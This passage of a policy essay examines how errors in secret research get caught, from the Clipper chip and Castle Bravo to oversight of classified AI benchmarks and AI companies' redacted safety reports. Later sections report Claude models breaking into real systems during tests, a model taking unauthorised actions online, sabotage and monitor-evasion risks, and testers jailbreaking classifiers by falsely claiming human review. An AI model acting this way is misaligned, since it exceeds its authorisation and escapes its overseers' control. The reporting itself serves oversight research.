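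The more embarrassing problem was in the system around the cipher, which Brickell and colleagues had left for a later report. Before two Clipper chips could communicate, each had to send the other a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the chip's serial number (32 bits), an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short code for detecting changes to the rest. Officials could use the block to recover the key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block, but it could verify only the checksum.

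Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, realised that this check was weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could generate random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took less than an hour. That block would contain no usable key, so the caller would have the NSA's strong encryption without the wiretap.

Blaze did not know how Skipjack worked or how the chip calculated the checksum, since both were classified. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalls that the NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish what he found. Blaze asked how the chips made people use the wiretap feature, which he could test by experiment, while most critics were asking whether the government could be trusted with the keys or whether the secret cipher was strong.

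Blaze may not have found an error the insiders had missed. Ferguson (1994), in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, reposted a reply in which the government maintained that the designers had fully understood such attacks. They had limited the block to 128 bits to satisfy industry, and had lengthened the serial number from 25 bits to 32 so that several manufacturers could make the chips. If they had given those seven bits to the checksum instead, the search would have taken 128 times as long. The government had an obvious reason to deny a blunder, but these details make its account plausible. Even if the designers knew of the weakness, secrecy kept the public from judging the compromise until Blaze tested it.

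### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Researchers working in secret can also make a correct discovery without seeing how much it matters. Public-key encryption lets people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented it several years before academics did.

Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, describes how he proved in 1970 that such a system was possible, after reading a wartime telephone company report in which the receiver of a call added noise to the line and then subtracted it. He couldn't find a practical method. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks did. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender turns the message M into a coded message C:

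C = M^N (mod N)

This means raising M to the power N and keeping the remainder after dividing by N. Only someone who knows P and Q can easily reverse it, and working them out from N is very hard if the primes are large. The method is essentially the one that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, now known as RSA. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, invented a key-agreement method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published independently in 1976. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997.

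Ellis thought that closed communities gave cryptographers enough contact with each other to ensure quality. The quality of the mathematics supports him, since academics reached the same methods independently. But one of GCHQ's own notes suggests that the community was too small. Williamson (1976) wrote in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" because he couldn't prove that his method was secure. He suspected a flaw in one way of speeding it up and asked colleagues to look for it. He also regretted that he lacked the background to understand relevant published research, and the academics who had that background couldn't see his note. This was the reverse of the withheld graphite measurement, since the problem was secret and much of the relevant knowledge was public.

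Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ never understood the significance of its discovery. Soldiers mostly communicate within a fixed chain of command, so GCHQ had little reason to think about strangers doing business with each other. Its researchers didn't come up with digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, but Diffie and Hellman did. Their ideas now underlie most of the security protocols regularly used on the internet, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

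Schneier goes too far in claiming that GCHQ didn't see its invention as a way to manage keys, since Ellis's account begins with the armed forces' trouble managing huge numbers of them. Schneier's claim that GCHQ missed digital signatures is stronger, because Ellis doesn't say that GCHQ thought of them. GCHQ also didn't anticipate an academic method based on the knapsack problem, but it lost little, as such methods turned out to be weak.

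### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

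The usual explanation, as in Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion*, is that the designers misunderstood their lithium fuel. In the common version, they overlooked how much the isotope lithium-7 would add to the explosion, since neutrons can turn it into tritium, a fusion fuel. If this were true, Bravo would be a good example of a closed group missing a basic fact.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Scientists did underestimate the lithium-7 reaction. A paper published on the day of the test put its likelihood at about a seventh of the modern value, although its measurements covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had a much better estimate, based mostly on existing measurements. But when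 Bates and Chadwick simulated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 made little difference to the yield. They asked Livermore, the other laboratory that designs nuclear explosives, to check, and its codes gave similar results.

They suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but few records survive and the real cause may never be known. Bravo is weak evidence that secrecy causes errors. Secrecy prevented outsiders from checking the prediction, but there is no good reason to think they would have corrected it, since the weapons laboratories had unusual expertise and the calculations of the time were crude.

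The lithium-7 story is better evidence that secrecy can preserve a wrong explanation. It appeared in Los Alamos's own internal documents as well as in popular histories, and nobody published a refutation for 70 years. Insiders could have tested it much earlier than the public could. Even now, outsiders have to take much of the correction on trust, because they can't repeat the calculation without the bomb's secret design.

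### How the weapons laboratories check each other

The Livermore check is a small example of the best-known system for finding errors in secret research. The US government set up Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The two laboratories design the nuclear parts of weapons, and Sandia designs most of the rest. The country has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so the laboratories have had to rely much more on simulations and on reviewing each other's work.

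Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them with people from elsewhere. In some, a team from Los Alamos or Livermore uses its own computer codes and physics models to assess a weapon the other laboratory is responsible for. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes four Livermore teams that assess Los Alamos weapons each year and brief its director. By law, each director must also have a "red team" that challenges the laboratory's own assessments.

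This arrangement addresses the shared blind spot because if two teams with different methods get the same answer, a fault in one method is unlikely to be the reason. If they disagree, they look for the cause, and this has settled some long-standing differences over how plutonium behaves. The National Academies also noted that these assessments have no winner or loser and don't decide funding, which makes it easier for the teams to be frank. In an earlier design competition, the laboratories criticised each other's work at a large meeting that included defence officials, which caused resentment that lasted for years.

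Two of the laboratories' examples fit the model particularly well. In one, Sandia's in-house reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety signal for a weapon's arming and firing system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it. In the other, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how plutonium ages, and someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a better way to study it, which both laboratories adopted.

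The National Academies judged the review processes "healthy and robust" but found that Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance for many reviews and that Sandia needed to use more outside experts. Some observers worried that the two design laboratories were becoming too similar as staff moved between them and shared codes. In the model, this similarity would raise b even if each reviewer became better informed.

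These examples are good evidence that secret review can catch serious errors, but they don't show what share it catches. The laboratories chose them, and nobody can count the errors that every reviewer missed. The country also pays for two large laboratories with overlapping expertise, which few secret AI projects could afford to copy.

### An AI trial reexamined

The clearest recent case in AI safety research is the Hong trial. Rodriguez and colleagues traced some of the novices' apparent failures in the lab to bad advice from chatbots. Active Site could have found this itself, because it had all the notebooks and transcripts.

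Repeating the analysis probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. The count of people who had requested the right DNA was accurate, but the analysis wrongly assumed that they had used it. Someone had to doubt that assumption and then read the notebooks. The trial's staff had little reason to do so, because the trial's main question was how many people finished, and the mistake didn't affect the answer.

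Rodriguez and colleagues could read those records partly because their organisations had helped with the trial. Such access can matter more than a fresh view. Anthropic itself, not an outsider, disclosed the faulty scoring in its DNA-screening test. In the model, a critic who sees only the scores has a q close to zero, however different their background.

### What the historical cases can support

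These cases show that closed groups sometimes miss things that people with a different background, or with a different question in mind, notice. They can't show that closed research contains more errors than open research, because they leave out errors that stayed secret. Bravo's error became public because nobody could hide a 15-megaton explosion. Blaze could test Clipper's wiretap feature because the government wanted the public to use Clipper and gave him the cards. A mistaken classified report on an AI model might never be tested in either way.

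The sample of famous failures also excludes errors that cleared reviewers found and quietly fixed, so it could make secret review look worse than it is. Open research has many undetected errors too. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and publishing a paper doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it.

An experiment like the *BMJ*'s would provide better evidence. An agency could take an old evaluation that it was ready to declassify, insert some known errors, and give it to cleared reviewers and outside researchers before publishing the original. The share of errors that each reviewer found would give an estimate of q. Errors that outsiders often found but almost no cleared reviewer did would suggest that cleared reviewers share a blind spot. No agency appears to have published such an experiment.

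## Who can check secret research done by or for the government

Without an experiment of that kind, the public has to trust insiders to catch mistakes in secret government research. Several oversight bodies have the staff and legal powers to check that officials obey the law and spend money properly. Checking that the science is right requires experts with clearances, enough time and no reason to please the agency, and few secret programmes outside nuclear weapons seem to have a permanent arrangement for this.

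A classified AI test could pass the first check and fail the second. For example, the NSA could buy its computers lawfully and follow the President's order exactly, but set the test's threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it.

| Body | What it may see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| **Congressional committees** | Classified material within their remit; staff need clearances | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |
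| **Inspectors general** | Nearly all of their own agency's records | Documents from outside the agency, but no changes within it |
| **Government Accountability Office (GAO)** | Most agency records, with an exception for intelligence | Nothing, though it can sue for some records |
| **Cleared advisory groups** | Whatever the sponsoring agency gives them | Nothing |
| **Interagency declassification panel** | The document under appeal | Declassification, unless the President overrules it |
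| **Courts** | The disputed document, if the judge asks for it | The release of records |

### Congressional committees

Members of Congress don't need security clearances to see classified information. By law, intelligence agencies such as the NSA must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Congress can cut a programme's budget, but the committees can't easily force an administration to obey a subpoena. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who refuse, and a civil lawsuit can take years.

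The committees are also short of staff. Lenhart (2026), a former congressional aide, reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that House committees had 2,233 staff in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023. Much of the fall came in 1995, when a new Republican majority kept a promise to cut committee staff by a third. Lenhart's example of a thorough inquiry is a House investigation of four technology companies in 2019 and 2020, which lasted 16 months and involved collecting almost 1.3 million documents and interviewing more than 240 people. An inquiry into a classified AI test would need fewer documents, but everyone who worked on it would need a clearance and some would need to understand AI evaluation.

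The agency under investigation may also control the evidence. When the Senate intelligence committee investigated the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, its staff had to read the files in a CIA building, on a network the agency had set up. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the part of the network reserved for the committee's staff.

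Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It isn't clear who would lead the investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

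### Inspectors general and the GAO

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The NSA's inspector general could find out whether the people who built the AI benchmark followed their own procedures, and could hire specialists to help. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive intelligence matters. The legal limits on removing inspectors general are also weak in practice. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

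The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the heads of the agencies it audits can't dismiss its staff. It has shown that an auditor can report on secret tests without revealing the secrets. In 2018 it reviewed several years of the Pentagon's attempts to hack its own weapons systems. It reported publicly that a two-person team had broken into a system within an hour and controlled it within a day, but didn't name the system.

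The GAO has the least power over the NSA, which runs the AI benchmark. The GAO can sue for most records that an agency withholds, but not for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence. A president could try to designate the NSA's AI tests as foreign intelligence to keep the GAO away from them.

### Cleared scientists

Advisory groups are the best suited of these bodies to check the science. JASON, whose reports on controlled research appear earlier, also does classified work. In 2006 it reviewed the nuclear laboratories' research on how plutonium ages and concluded that the plutonium in most US weapon types would last more than 100 years. Earlier estimates had been 45 to 60 years, so the review weakened the case for building a large new factory for replacement parts. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, warned the Pentagon that it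 could not count on its critical computer systems to work under attack from a sophisticated opponent.

But these groups depend on the agencies they advise. The agency usually chooses the question, supplies the data and decides how much to publish, and it can end the relationship. The Pentagon dropped its contract with JASON in 2019, though the National Nuclear Security Administration then took it over. In 2021 a new defence secretary dismissed hundreds of members of the Pentagon's advisory boards at once.

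A review by qualified people can still be too shallow, as a dispute over missile defence illustrates. Nira Schwartz, a former engineer at the contractor TRW, accused the company of exaggerating how well its software could distinguish warheads from decoys. The Pentagon asked a team from government-funded research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the software using data from a 1997 flight test. The team had about two months and concluded that the software was well designed and basically worked.

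The GAO examined this review in 2002 and found that the team had relied on data the contractors had already processed, without checking the raw data. It concluded that the team hadn't proved the software could pick out the warhead in the real test. The GAO could see that the evidence was inadequate without knowing whether the software worked. An auditor of an AI evaluation could similarly ask whether the reviewers read the transcripts or only the scores.

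MIT later tried to investigate a complaint about its own laboratory's part in the review, but the Pentagon refused to give the investigators the classified information they needed.

### Declassification appeals and the courts

The interagency panel that hears declassification appeals has released at least part of most documents it has ruled on. It decides whether secrecy is still justified, not whether the research is correct, and it has no power over Restricted Data. An appeal therefore helps to correct a mistake only if the panel releases the document and someone then reads it closely, which could take years because of the panel's backlog.

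Judges in freedom-of-information cases can read a disputed document in private, but they usually defer to an agency's sworn statement about the harm that disclosure would do, and they seldom order the release of classified material. The lawsuit over the AI testing framework could therefore reveal the government's rules without helping anyone check the benchmark.

In other lawsuits the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. It did so in Schwartz's lawsuit against TRW, and the judge dismissed the case. The modern form of the privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government and requested the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the report,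 and the justices did not read it before ruling.

Decades later, a victim's daughter found a copy of the report, which the Air Force had declassified. It described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. In 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that the government might have been worried about revealing details of the bomber itself. Even if it was, secrecy hid a safety failure for half a century, and a judge could have noticed that failure by reading the report in 1953.

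### Reporting a problem from inside

Someone who finds a mistake in classified work can lawfully tell a cleared supervisor who needs to know, an inspector general or, through the proper channels, an intelligence committee. They can't tell an uncleared scientist, even one more likely than anyone in government to understand the problem. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

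Intelligence employees and contractors mostly rely on a 1998 law to report concerns to Congress. They take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who normally has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence missed that deadline on a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after the Justice Department advised that it wasn't an "urgent concern" under the law. The committees received the complaint only after a public dispute.

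The law covers serious problems and deficiencies in intelligence activities, but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". In AI testing, an engineer who found that the scoring software was recording successful attacks as failures would have a strong complaint, but an objection that the threshold was too high might be dismissed as a difference of opinion.

Agencies may not punish people for using these channels, for example by demoting them or revoking their clearances. But the protection is hard to enforce because intelligence employees generally can't sue over retaliation. They appeal to inspectors general, and the final appeal goes to a panel of three, which can only recommend a remedy. Contractors' employees gained similar protection in 2018, but it may not help an engineer whose company submits a model for testing voluntarily, without a government contract. An early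 draft of a bill called the Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections for AI companies' employees, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The best-known technical complaint from inside the NSA had mixed results. In 2002 three retired NSA officials and a congressional aide told the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on a surveillance system called Trailblazer and neglecting a cheaper one. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, gave the investigators evidence. The investigators' secret 2004 report largely supported the complaint, but the NSA didn't cancel Trailblazer until 2006, after reportedly spending more than $1 billion. Drake had also gone to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 the government charged him under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors dropped the Espionage Act charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to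 a misdemeanour.

### Who could find a faulty AI test

If the NSA's benchmark had a software fault that cut models off before they could finish a long attack, dangerous models would get low scores, and officials wouldn't designate them as covered frontier models.

The NSA's own staff would have the best chance of noticing an error, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The White House order does require the director to consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. But that agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials by June, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and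 Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), so its advice may be less useful than it once was.

The developer knows its model better than anyone in government, but it is less likely to report the more dangerous kind of test error, which makes a model look safer than it is. Such an error lets the company release the model sooner, and its engineers may never learn that the score was wrong. The company will complain about an error that makes the model look too dangerous, because it then faces a review.

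An inspector general or the GAO could find the fault with the help of AI specialists, but someone would first have to suspect it. An official might do so after seeing a conflicting result, for example if the Commerce Department's centre or Britain's AI Security Institute had watched the same model complete the attack. The order doesn't require anyone to compare the results or to report to Congress on the benchmark's accuracy, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

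A fault would matter more as the testing expanded. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to every model, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### Bills before Congress in 2026

The main AI safety bills would have outsiders check companies but not the government's own tests. The most ambitious is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with bipartisan support. Large AI developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The very largest would also need a government-licensed verifier, which would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. Developers would have 72 hours to tell the department about a serious incident, such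 as the theft of model weights or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

Congress would learn much less, because from 2028 it would get only a yearly summary of the incidents, without company names or anything that could compromise national security. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The licensed verifiers could still expose a faulty government test indirectly, by finding a dangerous ability in a model that had passed it. But a verifier without a clearance wouldn't know the classified result, so an official would have to notice the contradiction.

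The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give Congress faster notice. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity by designated models, and the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to alert congressional leaders and the relevant committees to the most serious cases.

Two other proposals concern the Pentagon. A House subcommittee's draft of the annual defence bill would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise in testing, and would protect the people who report them (Mondaq, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026). This proposal comes closest to covering a faulty government test, though the draft was vague about how the programme would work. A bipartisan Senate bill would set reporting requirements for the department's large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan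 Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

None of these proposals appears to have become law. A Democratic member pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026), but it was still only a proposal at the start of November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The incident-reporting bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no later action. The House Science Committee approved a bill in June to put the Commerce Department's testing centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills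 Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its supporters can reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democratic majorities may be friendlier, but President Trump could still veto it.

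### Adding an outside assessor

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors to check the classified benchmark. Government officials would still make the final decision. These centres already have cleared experts and secure buildings, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

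This would be an improvement, since the centres could start without waiting years for clearances and rooms. But they are independent only of AI companies, not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. As in the earlier model of reviewers, the assessors might share the NSA's blind spots. The missile defence review had the same kind of reviewers, including some from Lincoln Laboratory, and they accepted the contractors' processed data. A team assessing AI would therefore need the raw transcripts, enough time to rerun some of the tests, and a few members who had never worked for the NSA.

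In *Message Incoming*, an earlier proposal from the Federation, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggested that Congress create a voluntary national hub for reporting AI failures and hazards. The hub would help people who find a problem but don't know whom to tell. It could collect unclassified warnings that a test had missed something, but classified complaints would still need a secure channel. De Mooy proposes that reviewers who fail to publish required information about their work be required to notify an inspector general or Congress. After repeated failures, their authority could expire unless Congress renewed it.

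### The case for closed oversight

Defenders of closed oversight argue that people are more candid when their rivals and the press can't read what they say, and the nuclear laboratories' private reviews of each other's weapons support this. Secrecy also protects the NSA's test questions, because a reviewer who published them to prove that one was faulty could make the rest unusable.

These are good reasons to keep the questions and some of the discussion private, but they don't justify letting the agency under review decide what its reviewers see, as the CIA and the Pentagon did. An agency could give a panel only its most favorable results and then tell Congress that independent experts had approved the test.

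The FRONTIER Act sensibly requires licensed verifiers of AI companies to describe in their reports any important limits on what the company let them see. Reviewers of a classified benchmark could similarly issue an unclassified statement listing the kinds of records they asked for and whether they got them, without revealing any test questions.

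## Who can check safety research that AI companies keep private

AI companies decide for themselves how much of their safety research to publish, and some tell readers what they have left out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) argues that new safeguards would make it much harder to use the company's models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It opens with a note that the internal version has more detail on proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining.

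Of these reasons for secrecy, only the second concerns an information hazard. The first protects the business, and the third mainly protects the company from criticism of unfinished work. Readers usually can't tell which reason explains a particular omission. For example, Anthropic's policy required it to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the ways people might misuse the model. Under that requirement, the company wrote only that the details of its threat models were "internal only".

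Critics can still examine the published evidence. In a public contest, 339 people got past an earlier version of the safeguards on the first of eight chemical weapons questions. Only four of them got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic itself pointed out the main weakness of this evidence, which is that the safeguards it planned to release used smaller classifiers and were designed to raise fewer false alarms. The new version blocked 98.3% of a set of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1% for the old version, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new version.

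Readers couldn't check whether Anthropic's classifiers were always running, though the company expected downtime to be rare. In August 2026, it disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Finding such a fault requires access to the company's systems and a reason to look.

### What METR found in October 2026

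METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has had some of this access. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) assessed whether the company's models might sabotage people's work, and was published with an internal review and one by METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions, studied internal documents and interviewed staff. When it reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked more than two dozen questions and judged the redactions against four criteria. Readers of that review could learn whether an outsider thought the redactions were fair, even though they couldn't see the redacted text themselves.

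METR had much less access for its review of October 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". They assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company didn't intend. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

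Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. That reason is less comforting because models keep improving, and it will no longer hold once they are capable enough. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

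The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since cases that a monitor handles badly could teach someone to evade it. But removing them also made the monitoring look better, so even a careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic.

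The reviewers had only Anthropic's written account, so, like the auditors in the missile defence case, they could criticise the evidence but couldn't test the system. To determine how weak the monitoring was, they would have needed to examine a sample of transcripts, or plant bad behaviour and see whether the monitors caught it.

### More access and more redactions

METR got far more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project took over eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate,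 though 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them.

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that its reviewers found most informative, which Anthropic redacted. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

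The reviewers could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public statement was consistent with these numbers, but it hid how close the company's estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about whether it had passed 2.

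This uncertainty affected the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other scientists might have helped with this problem, but they couldn't see the evidence.

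Preparing for an outside review can also expose a company's mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so an independent check of a sample would still be useful.

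### What government testers see

Government testers have had a different kind of access, which is better suited to finding weaknesses in safeguards than to judging a company's overall argument. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute could use models with full, partial, or no safeguards. They also received details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known vulnerabilities, and the company's internal rules on which requests to block.

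The testers could see the scores that the classifiers gave their prompts, so they could tell when a failed attack had come close and adjust it. Someone attacking the public version of a model learns only whether an attack worked. The testers found they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the request. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of the system instead of just blocking that one attack.

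Anthropic chose which of these findings to describe, and it had an interest in presenting the ones it had fixed. The agencies' own publications are therefore an important check. CAISI has published little since officials reportedly told it to stop in June 2026. The British institute said in 2024 that it would publish some of its results, leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security material, and keep its detailed methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. In a report that May, it referred to five models by colour instead of name.

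The institute can be more forthcoming when something goes wrong. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5, which it was testing without the usual cyber safeguards, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The disclosure was therefore embarrassing for the institute as well as for Anthropic, which is some evidence that the institute publishes more than what suits its partners. But it depends on companies to share unreleased models voluntarily, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

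### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

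California's list doesn't include an analysis being preliminary, which was one of Anthropic's reasons in 2025. This may make little difference, because the law requires only summaries, and a company can leave an unfinished analysis out of a summary without redacting anything. Companies must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public can't obtain these through a records request.

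SB 53 also gives whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report. The protections don't cover disclosures to journalists or outside scientists, or reports by external reviewers, who aren't employees.

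New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. State legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days. The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law gives whistleblowers some protection, including those who are independent contractors.

The European Union gives its regulator more information. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, agree to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted safety report on each of their riskiest models. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive material removed. Signatories must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code is voluntary,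 but following it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines on these developers since August 2026.

None of these rules lets an independent scientist demand the evidence behind a company's claim. The American ones may not last either. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to criticism of the company by pointing out that it had supported SB 53 when doing so was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version.

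### A committee for withholding decisions

The July 2026 proposal *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would add a procedure that the law lacks. One motive was a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was tiny and only one person coded it, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is about 28%.

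Under the proposal, a team would choose one of four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, private access for vetted outsiders, or delayed release with an immediate public notice. To restrict anything, the team would need a committee of at least three people, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert. The committee would have to record the possible misuse, how likely and how serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, the chosen level of disclosure, and a review date.

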